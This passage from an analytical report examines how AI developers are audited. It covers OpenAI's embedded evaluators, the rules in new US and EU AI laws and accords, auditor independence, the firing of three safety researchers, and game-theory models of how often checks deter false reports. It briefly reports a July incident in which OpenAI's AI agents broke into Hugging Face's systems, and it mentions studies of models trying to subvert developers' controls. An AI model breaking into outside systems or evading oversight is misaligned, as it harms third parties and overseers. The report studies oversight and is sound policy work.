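| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
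| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Serves mainly OpenAI's own researchers, but also publishes findings |

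The METR agreement shows how an auditor can be independent within limits set by someone else. METR can choose which transcripts to search and which experiments to run, but only for the one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomed the agreements but pointed out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. All four could therefore do excellent work without discovering that OpenAI had broken one of them.

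Auditors also have limited access to people. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need people, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. At OpenAI, Apollo can talk freely only with employees the company has approved. If another employee approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

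Apollo may publish what OpenAI employees tell its assessors only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement. This right is valuable because readers who know about a gap can trust the conclusions less, though they still won't learn what the employee said.

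Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that in an independent investigation, OpenAI would not have the final say on so much of what the assessors examine. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms the article criticises also appear in the assessors' own announcements.

Longer and deeper access could further weaken auditors' independence. Chiodo worries that auditors who have a desk at the company and join the staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Neither cited a case of this among embedded AI evaluators, who are too new to have much of a record.

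### The White House accord and the laws

OpenAI linked its November agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. Each company committed to internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* (2026) notes that it does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. Each company can therefore hire its own auditor and agree with that auditor on what to examine.

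Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. She also warns that customers may mistake a favourable report on a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai's company sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but her objection follows from the wording of the accord.

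Legislation gives outsiders more say in some places than in others:

| Rule | Who is covered, and on what | Who sets the scope | From when | Maximum penalty | Does the developer know the scope in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six signatories, on whether their controls work | The company and the auditor it picks | 29 September 2026 | None | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, on those risks | The Code names four risks; the developer picks the evaluator | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | None for leaving the Code; fines for breaching the AI Act | Yes |
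| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Providers of general-purpose models, on compliance or systemic risk | The European Commission's AI Office | 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | When the request arrives |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, on their safety frameworks and incidents | The developer; the Act requires no outside audit | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Yes, for any audit it commissions |

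The four risks in the EU Code are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory can't leave one out just because its results look bad. It must also bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or the company has searched early and seriously and found nobody suitable. NPR describes outside evaluation in the EU as a recommendation, while *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) states that the Code requires it in certain cases. Both can be true because signing the Code is voluntary.

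Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and can demand access to the model and its source code. The developer doesn't choose who does the evaluation or what it covers. These evaluations can surprise a developer, but they can't replace routine audits. The AI Office may use this power only when the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its panel of scientists.

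Two California bills from 2025 took other approaches. SB 813, as its author proposed it that spring, would have let the state license private organisations to certify AI developers. The certifier would have set the standards, so developers would have known them beforehand. Developers could have stayed out without penalty, but those that took part would have gained a defence in some lawsuits over injuries. This would have given developers a reason to submit to audits, but also to prefer a lenient certifier.

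The 2025 text of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and created a channel for reporting auditor misconduct. Such rules can help keep out incompetent or compromised auditors, but they do not specify what an auditor gets to see.

### What an auditor stands to lose

An auditor paid by the company she audits may be reluctant to risk losing it as a client. Koivula and Tlaie cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and ignored signs of fraud. They add that AI assessors may own shares in a company they assess, hope to work there later, or depend on a single customer.

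Refusing fees removes only some of these pressures. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it gets access to unreleased models and doesn't pay for all the computing it uses on the companies' products. NPR quotes METR's disclosure that this "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies." METR also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with them.

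An evaluator like METR depends on AI developers for access to their models, much as an accounting firm depends on its clients for fees. Without access, the evaluator can't do its most valuable research, and it can't get the same unreleased model from anyone else. An accounting firm that loses a client can look for another, but only a handful of companies build frontier models.

Auditors without such ties are hard to find. The head of Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, whose background is in nuclear safety, said that people with the necessary expertise have probably crossed paths during their careers.

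Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund that would select and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They put that spending at $19 billion to $100 billion for top companies, so each would contribute about $10 million to $50 million, which they consider comparable to the audit fees of large American corporations. They also propose rotating assessors between companies and creating a protected channel for reporting interference.

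The fund would make an assessor's next fee depend less on a favourable report. A developer could still give a critical assessor less time or fewer documents, so the fund would also need rules on access. Its independence would also depend on who ran it. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, to provide the first money, but an independent non-profit to administer it.

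### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, into a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of the software company Hugging Face. According to Mother Jones, a team of three had two days on site at first and six in total, and it had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it considered less reliable than human researchers.

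OpenAI suspected three employees of leaking information about the design of its models to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher then at Redwood, whom METR had contracted for the Hugging Face investigation. The Wall Street Journal reports that security staff asked the employees to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used Signal's disappearing messages to chat with him. A week later, OpenAI fired all three.

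OpenAI says that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. In a 9 October statement, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three described in their open letter. The company told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

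The three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired because of how he communicated with METR (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang was told she was fired for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove this access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to the press.

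The public evidence doesn't show who is right, because OpenAI has not published the findings of its investigation. A company can have good reasons to punish leaks, and auditors also need to keep secrets to be given access. But the dismissals can discourage cooperation with auditors even if OpenAI's account is correct. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties, and he wants companies to set clear rules for contact with auditors. Employees who don't know which conversations could get them fired will tend to say less, so auditors will learn less from them even with the same formal access.

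### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on what happens when someone other than the audited company chooses and pays the auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution and report the readings to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative in a two-year experiment with 473 plants.

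They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. In the new system:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a negotiated fee from the plant.
- A separate technical team repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings shortly afterwards.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

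Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors had therefore cleared at least 88% of the violators. Many of their reported readings lay just below the limit, as one would expect if they wrote down whatever number was needed to pass.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully only where the new rules applied. A lack of skill or equipment is therefore unlikely to be the only reason the old readings were wrong. The plants' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

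The experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to whoever hires them and to the prospect of a second check. But the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat readings together, so the results do not show how much each contributed. An AI regulator that copied only central payment might get much less than the full effect.

Three larger differences make the Gujarat results hard to apply to AI. Pollution has legal limits, whereas AI developers largely set their own danger thresholds. A second team can remeasure a chimney's emissions for a modest sum, but repeating an AI evaluation that relies on experts can cost as much as the original. Gujarat also had many plants and auditors to match at random, while AI has few developers and few evaluators competent to test their models.

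The regulator in Gujarat decided which pollutants the auditors had to measure, so the experiment changed who chose the auditor but not who set the scope. It therefore can't show what an honest auditor achieves when the company decides what she may examine. If AI developers kept that power, auditors paid from a central fund could write accurate reports that covered only the subjects that suited the developers.

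### Paying auditors for vigilance

Auditors could instead earn a bounty for each problem they find. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) uses a mathematical model to argue that this can fail. The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. A careful auditor exposes an unsafe company 60% of the time but loses 1 unit because good tools and staff are expensive. A careless auditor breaks even and exposes nobody. The government can't directly tell the two kinds of auditor apart, but companies see which kind they face before deciding whether to be safe.

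Bova and colleagues compare two ways of paying auditors. Under the first, the government pays only for unsafe companies that the auditor catches. Under the second, which they call a vigilant incentive, it pays every auditor but takes the money back if it later discovers that she missed unsafe behaviour. With a payment of 1.2 units, auditors earn the following:

| What the companies do | Bounty: careful | Bounty: careless | Vigilant: careful | Vigilant: careless |
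|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always act unsafely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Act safely only if the auditor is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The −0.28 is the loss of 1 plus a 60% chance of earning 1.2. The −0.57 is lower because companies compete in pairs, and an auditor keeps the vigilant payment only if she catches both unsafe rivals, which has a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6).

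The last row matters most, because companies that can see the quality of an audit have a reason to adapt to it. When a careful auditor arrives, they act safely, so she catches nobody and earns no bounty, however large it is. She then stops being careful, and the companies become unsafe again. The vigilant payment rewards her for deterring them. If careless auditors never catch anyone, the payment only has to exceed the 1 unit of extra profit they make over careful ones.

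Vigilant payment does not work perfectly even in the model. If all companies are safe, a careless auditor earns 1.2 and a careful one only 0.2, so auditors can become complacent and unsafe behaviour can return. When Bova and colleagues simulated how auditors and companies imitate their more successful peers, many but not all auditors became careful. The benefit was weaker with 10 AI companies than with 50, which is a serious limitation because there are so few frontier developers. When the danger was low, auditors who were very good at detecting unsafe behaviour made companies more cautious than was best for society.

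Gujarat's bonus in the second year followed a similar principle, since it rewarded accurate readings whether or not a plant broke the limit. But in Gujarat, a second team could find an auditor's mistakes within days. The government in the model has to monitor AI incidents to learn what auditors missed, and some failures may come to light only after serious harm, or never. It also has to decide which failures an auditor should have caught. If a developer's contract barred an auditor from checking a dimension, taking back her fee for a failure there would be unfair, so the payment would give her no reason to care about what the developer had left out.

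## How the chance of being checked deters false reports

An auditor can deter false reports without checking every claim, as long as the developer expects to lose more by lying than it would gain. How often she must check depends on what the developer gains from a false report she misses, what it loses from one she exposes, and how good her checks are. Economists study this problem with inspection games, the simplest kind of audit game, in which one party decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to check.

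### A game with one claim

Suppose a developer gets a worrying test result. It can report the result truthfully, which brings no gain or loss, or publish a reassuring falsehood. A false report gains the developer 2 if the auditor misses it and costs 8 if she exposes it. A check costs the auditor 1 and exposes a false report with a probability of 0.8. A missed falsehood does 10 units of harm to the public she works for, so a successful check is worth 10. She has to decide whether to check without knowing what the developer did. On average, the two sides end up with:

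| | Honest report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor checks | Auditor −1, developer 0 | Auditor −3, developer −6 |
| Auditor doesn't check | Auditor 0, developer 0 | Auditor −10, developer 2 |

In every cell of the table, one side would do better by changing its choice. If the auditor always checks, the developer stays honest and the checks waste money. If she stops checking, the developer starts to lie, so she should check again. The only equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, is for both to act unpredictably.

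Let *a* be the chance that the auditor checks. The developer's average gain from lying is:

2 × (1 − 0.8*a*) − 8 × 0.8*a* = 2 − 8*a*

This is zero when *a* = 0.25. The developer always lies if she checks less often than that, and never lies if she checks more often. If the developer lies with probability *ℓ*, a check prevents 10 units of harm with probability 0.8*ℓ*. A check costs 1, so its expected benefit equals its cost when 8*ℓ* = 1, or *ℓ* = 0.125. In equilibrium, the auditor checks 25% of the time and the developer lies 12.5% of the time. On average, 12.5 out of 100 such reports are false, and she exposes 2.5 of those.

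The 12.5% can also be the auditor's estimate of the probability that a particular claim is false, so the figure makes sense even if the developer doesn't decide at random whether to report falsely.

The overall chance of exposure, here 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%, is what deters the developer. In the earlier example of an auditor who could regrade only 4 of 16 expert reports, that chance was 6.25%. With these payoffs, the developer would gain 1.375 on average by lying to that auditor, and the penalty would have to rise from 8 to 30 to bring that gain down to zero.

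### What cheaper checks change

If the cost of a check falls from 1 to 0.5, the auditor breaks even when 8*ℓ* = 0.5, so lying falls to 6.25%. The checking rate stays at 25%, because the cost of a check does not appear in the developer's calculation.

Cheaper checks lead to fewer false reports, but not to more checks in the long run. At first, the auditor would want to check everything, because with 12.5% of reports false, each check prevents 1 unit of harm on average and now costs only 0.5. But the developer would respond by filing fewer false reports, which makes checks less worthwhile. The two sides are in balance again only when false reports are so rare that a check prevents barely as much harm as it costs, and when the checking rate is back at the level that leaves the developer indifferent between honest and false reporting.

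In general, if a missed lie gains the developer *G*, an exposed one costs it *P*, a check has detection power *d* and cost *c*, and a successful check is worth *V*:

checking rate = *G* / [*d* × (*G* + *P*)]

lying rate = *c* / (*d* × *V*)

These formulas hold as long as both rates come out below 100%.

| Change from the original example | Checking rate | Lying rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 12.5% |
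| Check costs 0.5 | 25% | 6.25% |
| Penalty of 18 instead of 8 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Check never misses a lie | 20% | 10% |
| Check costs 0.5 but has a detection power of only 0.3 | 66.7% | 16.7% |

A higher penalty saves the auditor work but does not reduce lying, because she responds by checking less. A cheaper check reduces lying only if it lowers the cost per lie exposed. As the last row shows, if an automated check costs half as much as an expert's but catches less than half as many lies, lying goes up.

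*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) applies the same reasoning to ticket inspections on public transport in Munich. In this model, the share of passengers that inspectors should check equals the fare divided by the fine, and the share who travel without a ticket equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. With an invented fare of €3, a fine of €60 and a cost of €1.50 per check, inspectors would check 5% of passengers and 2.5% would cheat, or 1.25% if each check cost half as much.

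Avenhaus reports that the figures for Munich roughly matched the formula for the checking rate. In his equilibrium the fines exactly cover the cost of the inspectors, but the city treasurer complained in 1997 that they covered only about half. To explain the shortfall, Avenhaus suggests that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time, and that passengers differ too much in when and how often they travel. A single city is weak evidence for the theory, but the first explanation also matters for AI, because a developer that can see a check coming does not face the average checking rate.

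### Announcing the checks in advance

So far, neither side has been able to make a binding promise. The auditor can do much better if she can commit, which means announcing a checking rate and keeping to it. At an announced rate of 26%, a lie loses the developer 0.08 on average, so it always tells the truth. She spends 0.26 per claim on checks, and the public suffers no harm. Without commitment, her checks and the harm from missed lies total 1.25 per claim.

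Once she can commit, cheaper checks halve her bill to 0.13 per claim, or let her cover twice as many claims for the same money. They can't reduce lying further because it is already at zero.

A promise to check is hard to keep. Once the developer believes it and behaves honestly, every check finds nothing, and an auditor with a tight budget will be tempted to skip some. If the developer expects her to skip checks, the promise no longer deters false reports. Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, studies this problem in income tax. A government that can't commit to an audit policy can get the same result as if it could by delegating the decision to a manager, whose pay follows a simple scheme based on publicly observable totals. The government does worse if it keeps control and promises to base its audits on the same totals. This is an argument for separating the body that carries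 out AI audits from the body that wants to save money on them.

Commitment also helps only if the auditor wants to prevent lies rather than catch them. If the 10 units were a bounty for each exposed lie, she would prefer to announce a rate of 24%, at which the developer always lies and she earns 0.24 × 7 = 1.68 per claim. Avenhaus makes the same point about Munich, where a single ticket inspector would collect plenty of fines because so few passengers would pay their fares, but the transport authority wants passengers to pay.

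Committing to check reports also cannot make up for a penalty that is too small. If the penalty for exposure is 0.5 instead of 8, and the auditor checks every report, the expected payoff from lying is 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0. Checking every report is then only just enough to deter lying, and with any smaller penalty the developer gains by lying even when it knows the auditor will check.

An auditor can also accuse an honest developer by mistake. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) trace the field to arms control studies of the 1960s and treat an inspection as a statistical test of somebody who may be trying to beat it. The inspector must balance missed violations against false alarms, which weaken deterrence because honest parties can be punished too. If 5% of checks on honest developers end in a false accusation that also brings a loss of 8, the checking rate needed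 to deter lying in the example rises from 25% to 26.3%.

In the arms control model that Avenhaus solves, false alarms have a larger effect. The inspected state breaks the treaty some of the time if the inspector only chooses whether to verify, but complies if the inspector always verifies and credibly announces how readily an alarm will go off. The inspector's best choice is the lowest false alarm rate that still deters violations.

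### Random checks, costly punishments and scarce expertise

Economists studying loans and insurance reached similar conclusions. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) asks how to write a contract when only one party can see the outcome and the other must pay to verify it. For example, a lender would like a firm to pay 60 after a good year, when it earns 100, and 30 after a bad year, when it earns 40. If the lender never checks, the firm will always claim a bad year. In Townsend's basic solution, the firm pays a fixed sum unless it declares a bad year, and the lender audits every such declaration. He points out that this resembles an ordinary bond with a costly bankruptcy procedure.

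If a firm must pay out more after a good year, it has no reason to report one falsely, so nobody needs to audit that report. Likewise, an auditor of AI developers can usually spend less on checking a claim that a model is dangerous than on checking a claim that it is safe.

Townsend also shows that auditing every bad year can be wasteful. Suppose the firm loses everything if an audit exposes a false claim. After a good year, honesty leaves it with 40, and lying leaves it with 70 if no audit follows. If the firm cares only about its average income, honesty is at least as good as lying once the chance of an audit reaches 3 in 7, or about 43%, so the lender can skip about 57% of audits without encouraging lies. With harsh enough punishments, audits can be very rare, but their chance must stay above zero.

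Rewards can replace some of the checks. If the auditor in the inspection game pays 2 to every developer whose report passes a check, a checking rate of about 21% is enough to deter false reports, down from 25%, even though a liar whose report passes a check also collects the reward. The auditor can fund the rewards by charging every developer about 0.42 beforehand, and an honest developer recovers this fee on average through the rewards.

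The models so far have assumed that penalties do not harm the organization imposing them. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) drops that assumption. Its example is a hospital that wants to stop its staff from snooping in patients' records. The hospital can audit one of many possible violations, and it announces both the probability of auditing each one and the size of the punishment. An employee then picks the violation that benefits them most, given those probabilities and the punishment. Threatening a harsher punishment does more harm to the hospital, whether or not it punishes anyone, because fear makes for a bad workplace.

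The same trade-off can be added to the inspection game. Suppose each unit of penalty costs the auditor 0.025 per claim, perhaps because frightened developers volunteer less information. With an announced rate just high enough to deter lying, her costs are:

| Penalty | Checking rate | Cost of checks | Cost of the threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.075 | 0.575 |
| 8 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
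| 18 | 12.5% | 0.125 | 0.45 | 0.575 |

A penalty of 8 leads to the smallest loss. Fear of penalties could do considerable harm in AI auditing, which depends on cooperation. Anthropic corrected its first answer to METR about training pressure on its models' written reasoning after rechecking its own records. A company that expected a heavy fine for the first answer might have checked less carefully.

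Blocki and colleagues also show that the best combination of audits and punishment is hard to compute. An auditor can't just raise the punishment until results stop improving, because results may get worse and then improve again. The 2013 paper gives a method for finding, in a reasonable time, a plan as close to the best one as the auditor likes.

A second paper by Blocki, Christin and colleagues, *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014), allows several auditors, each able to check only some of the targets. For example, a system card might make five claims about biology when the only biologist has time to check one. However she randomises, the five claims' chances of being checked can't add up to more than 100%. Deterring a lie on every claim would take a 25% chance for each, or 125% in total, so at least one claim stays below the level that deters. Hiring more cybersecurity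 experts would not help, because they can't check claims about biology.

An auditor with too little capacity can also try to make lying less profitable. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, study how a principal should divide a good among people who all want as much as possible when the principal can audit only some of them. The best scheme combines random audits of selected people with changes to how much each person gets. In the inspection game, halving the developer's gain from an undetected lie, from 2 to 1, cuts the audit rate needed to deter lying from 25% to about 14%. A regulator might reduce that gain by limiting how widely a company can sell a new model until an auditor has had time to check the claims about it.

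### The case that cheaper checks cannot hurt

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) makes the strongest theoretical case for cheaper checks. It models a large number of agents, each belonging to one of several ranked types, such as welfare applicants with different amounts of savings. Each agent knows its own type, reports a type to the auditor, and gets a payment that depends on the report. The auditor knows how common each type is and announces in advance how often she will check each possible report. A check costs her a fixed amount and always exposes a lie, and the liar then pays a penalty at least as large as the payment.

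Suppose developers rate their models' safety as basic, good or excellent. The ratings are worth 1, 2 and 3 to them, and a developer caught lying loses 5. A developer that falsely claims "excellent" gets, on average, 3 minus 5 times the chance of a check. The auditor never checks "basic", since nobody gains by falsely claiming it.

| Checks on "good" | Checks on "excellent" | What the best lie brings | Who lies |
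|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 20% | Just over 40% | Just under 1 | Nobody |
| 10% | 30% | 1.5 | Developers with a basic model, who claim either higher rating |
| 20% | 15% | 2.25 | Developers with a basic or good model, who all claim "excellent" |

Das and colleagues prove that behaviour always follows this pattern. What a developer gains by lying depends on the rating it claims, not the one it deserves, so the same lies are best for every developer. A developer lies if its true rating is worth less to it than the best lie, and tells the truth if its true rating is worth more. The developers with the least safe models are therefore the first to lie, and the auditor has to check the most flattering reports most often.

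Das and colleagues also assume that when several outcomes are possible, the agents settle on the one that is worst for the auditor. In one of their examples, with two equally common types, low types are indifferent between honesty and lying when the auditor checks exactly 25% of high reports. Under the worst-case assumption they all lie, and the auditor's payoff is 0.25. If she checks slightly more than 25%, they all tell the truth and her payoff is almost 1.875. She has no single best rate, because she can always do better by checking slightly less, as long as the rate stays above 25%.

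The worst case matters even more when the auditor has a fixed number of checks. Suppose 60 of 100 developers have basic models, 20 have good ones and 20 have excellent ones. If they all report honestly, the auditor can keep them honest with slightly more than 12 checks, covering just over 20% of the 20 "good" reports and 40% of the 20 "excellent" ones. But if she has 15 checks and all 100 developers claim "excellent", she can check only 15% of them, a lie is worth 2.25, and no developer has a reason to return to honest reporting. By a formula that Das and colleagues derive, everyone claiming the top rating is a possible outcome whenever she can check no more than 20% of all developers. She can rule it out by promising to check just over 40% of "excellent" claims, however many arrive. This works only if developers believe she could fund more than 40 checks, although she will never need to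 make that many if they believe it.

According to Proposition 2 in the paper, neither cheaper checks nor higher penalties can make the auditor worse off or reduce social welfare, which is the total benefit to the auditor and the agents after paying for the checks. The proof is that if checks become cheaper, the auditor can keep her old plan and pay less for it. If the penalty doubles, she can halve all her checking rates. The average punishment for each lie stays the same, so the agents behave as before, and she saves half the cost of checking.

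The proposition is not a claim that fewer agents will lie. The auditor maximises either her own payoff, which includes the penalties she collects, or social welfare, and either aim can allow some lying. In one of the paper's simulations, when nearly everyone belongs to the top type, the best plan is to let the rest falsely claim to belong to it, because keeping them honest would cost more than it is worth. In another, Das and colleagues raise the cost of a check from 0.6 to 0.9 and find no visible change in the best checking rates. Over this range, cheaper checks would save the auditor money without making anyone more honest.

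### How well the model fits AI developers

Cheaper checks should leave the auditor no worse off, whatever the developers are like, because she can keep her old plan and spend less on it. This assumes that she can commit to a plan and accounts for all the harm developers can do. The argument about penalties also assumes that threatening harsher ones has no downside for her, which Blocki and colleagues deny. Even if she is no worse off, she may still be unable to deter anyone. Whether she can depends on how closely developers resemble the agents in the model.

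Das and colleagues assume that a check always exposes a lie, and they leave imperfect checks as an open problem. If checks miss a fixed share of lies, their model needs little change. With a detection power of 0.8, a penalty of 5 deters as much as a penalty of 4 with perfect detection, so the auditor must check 50% of "excellent" ratings instead of 40%. With a detection power of 0.4, she must check every one. Below that, she can't stop developers with basic models from claiming "excellent", however cheap the checks are. Detection power may be high enough when an auditor re-marks a large sample of transcripts, but it may be too low when she has to judge whether a company tried hard enough to bring out an AI model's abilities. Chance errors in a test can also make an honest developer look like a liar.

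The model has so many agents that no single one affects the outcome, but only a handful of companies build frontier AI. With so few companies, it is harder to verify that an auditor keeps her word. If she promises to check 25% of 1,000 claims and checks none, she has clearly broken her promise. But if she promises to check each of five companies with a probability of 25%, there is about a 24% chance that she will check none of them even if she keeps that promise. A large company can also bargain over the audit rule itself, which a welfare applicant can't do. If it can keep a claim out of the audit, penalties won't deter it from making that claim falsely, because the claim has no chance of being checked.

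Penalties are the weakest part of this deterrent. Suppose a false claim lets a company release a model early and earn an extra $100 million. If caught, the company loses that gain and pays $1 million, the most that New York's new law allows for a first violation. Even if it knows that the auditor will check and that she catches 80% of lies, it gains 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 1 = $19.2 million on average by lying. The penalty would have to be $25 million to remove the gain. Lost customers, lawsuits and a damaged reputation may cost far more than the fine, but nobody has measured how much, and the loss could be small if the public can't tell a lie from an honest dispute over methods.

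Each agent in the model also reports a single type, whereas a system card contains many claims that the auditor can check to different degrees. The agents know their type before they report it, but an AI developer has to run tests to find out how dangerous its AI system is, and it can avoid lying by never running the test that would have given a worrying result.

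## What a developer chooses to test and what it chooses to report

A developer that never publishes a false number still decides which tests to run, how often to run them and which results to put in the system card. The inspection game leaves out these choices because its developer has one result and either reports it truthfully or lies. How much a system card with only true numbers misleads readers depends on what they infer from the missing results.

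### Why silence should count as bad news

Suppose a safety test gives scores from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), all equally likely, and customers value a model at the score they expect it to have. Customers know that every developer has run the test. If nobody published, customers would value every model at the average, 3, so developers with a 4 or a 5 would gain by publishing. Once they do, customers can infer that a silent developer has a 1, 2 or 3. Those scores average 2, so developers with a 3 publish too. The developers still silent have a 1 or a 2, which average 1.5, so those with a 2 also publish, and only developers with a 1 have nothing to gain by publishing.

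Economists call this unravelling. The classic references are Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). In Milgrom's model, buyers expect any product information that a salesman withholds to be unfavourable. If the same held for AI, developers would publish their safety results without a law requiring it.

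The argument rests on five premises:

- The developer has a result, and readers know that it has one.
- The developer can keep quiet but can't lie. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* ties the result to antifraud laws strong enough to hold sellers to the truth.
- Publishing costs nothing.
- Everyone agrees on which results are better, and the developer gains by looking better.
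- Readers notice what is missing and draw the right conclusion.

A modest downside to publishing is enough to stop the process early. If that downside is 0.6, a developer with a 2 keeps quiet, because publishing would gain it only 0.5. AI developers can face real downsides of this kind, for instance when a full account of a biology test would help an attacker.

Readers may also misjudge what a developer leaves out. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which people could hand decisions to an AI system chosen from a pool that included bad ones. Without any information on quality, participants used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common. Labels that gave each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, helped enough to offset a doubling of the number of bad systems. Because the researchers decided what the labels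 contained, the experiment tests how buyers respond to disclosure, not what sellers choose to disclose. The results suggest that people make good use of the information they are given but are poor at judging what they can't see, and unravelling depends on that judgment.

### When outsiders can't tell whether a test took place

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, dropped the first premise. Some sellers in his model have nothing to disclose, and buyers can't tell which. Suppose only half of all developers have run the test, and those with a 1 or a 2 keep quiet. Then 50% of developers are silent because they have no result, and another 20% are silent because they have a bad one. Customers value a silent developer's model at:

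(0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) / 0.7 ≈ 2.57

A developer that scores 3 still gains by publishing, and one that scores 2 gains by hiding its score, so no developer has a reason to switch. The process stops there, with two of the five possible scores hidden.

| Developers that have a result | Scores that stay hidden | Value of a silent developer's model |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.71 |
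| 50% | 1 and 2 | 2.57 |
| 10% | 1 and 2 | 2.94 |

In the third row, a developer with the worst possible score gets a valuation of 2.57 by not reporting it. Part of that valuation is taken from developers that really ran no test, whose models would otherwise be valued at 3.

Because tests sometimes fail or go unfinished, a developer can also withhold a bad result without readers being able to tell. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller's test is occasionally inconclusive. When it reveals low quality, he stays silent, and buyers can't tell whether he is hiding a bad result or the test failed. Tests of AI models often fail or give unclear results, as METR's time horizon measurement for GPT-5.6 Sol did, so a result could be missing from a system card for many innocent reasons.

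### When a duty to publish discourages testing

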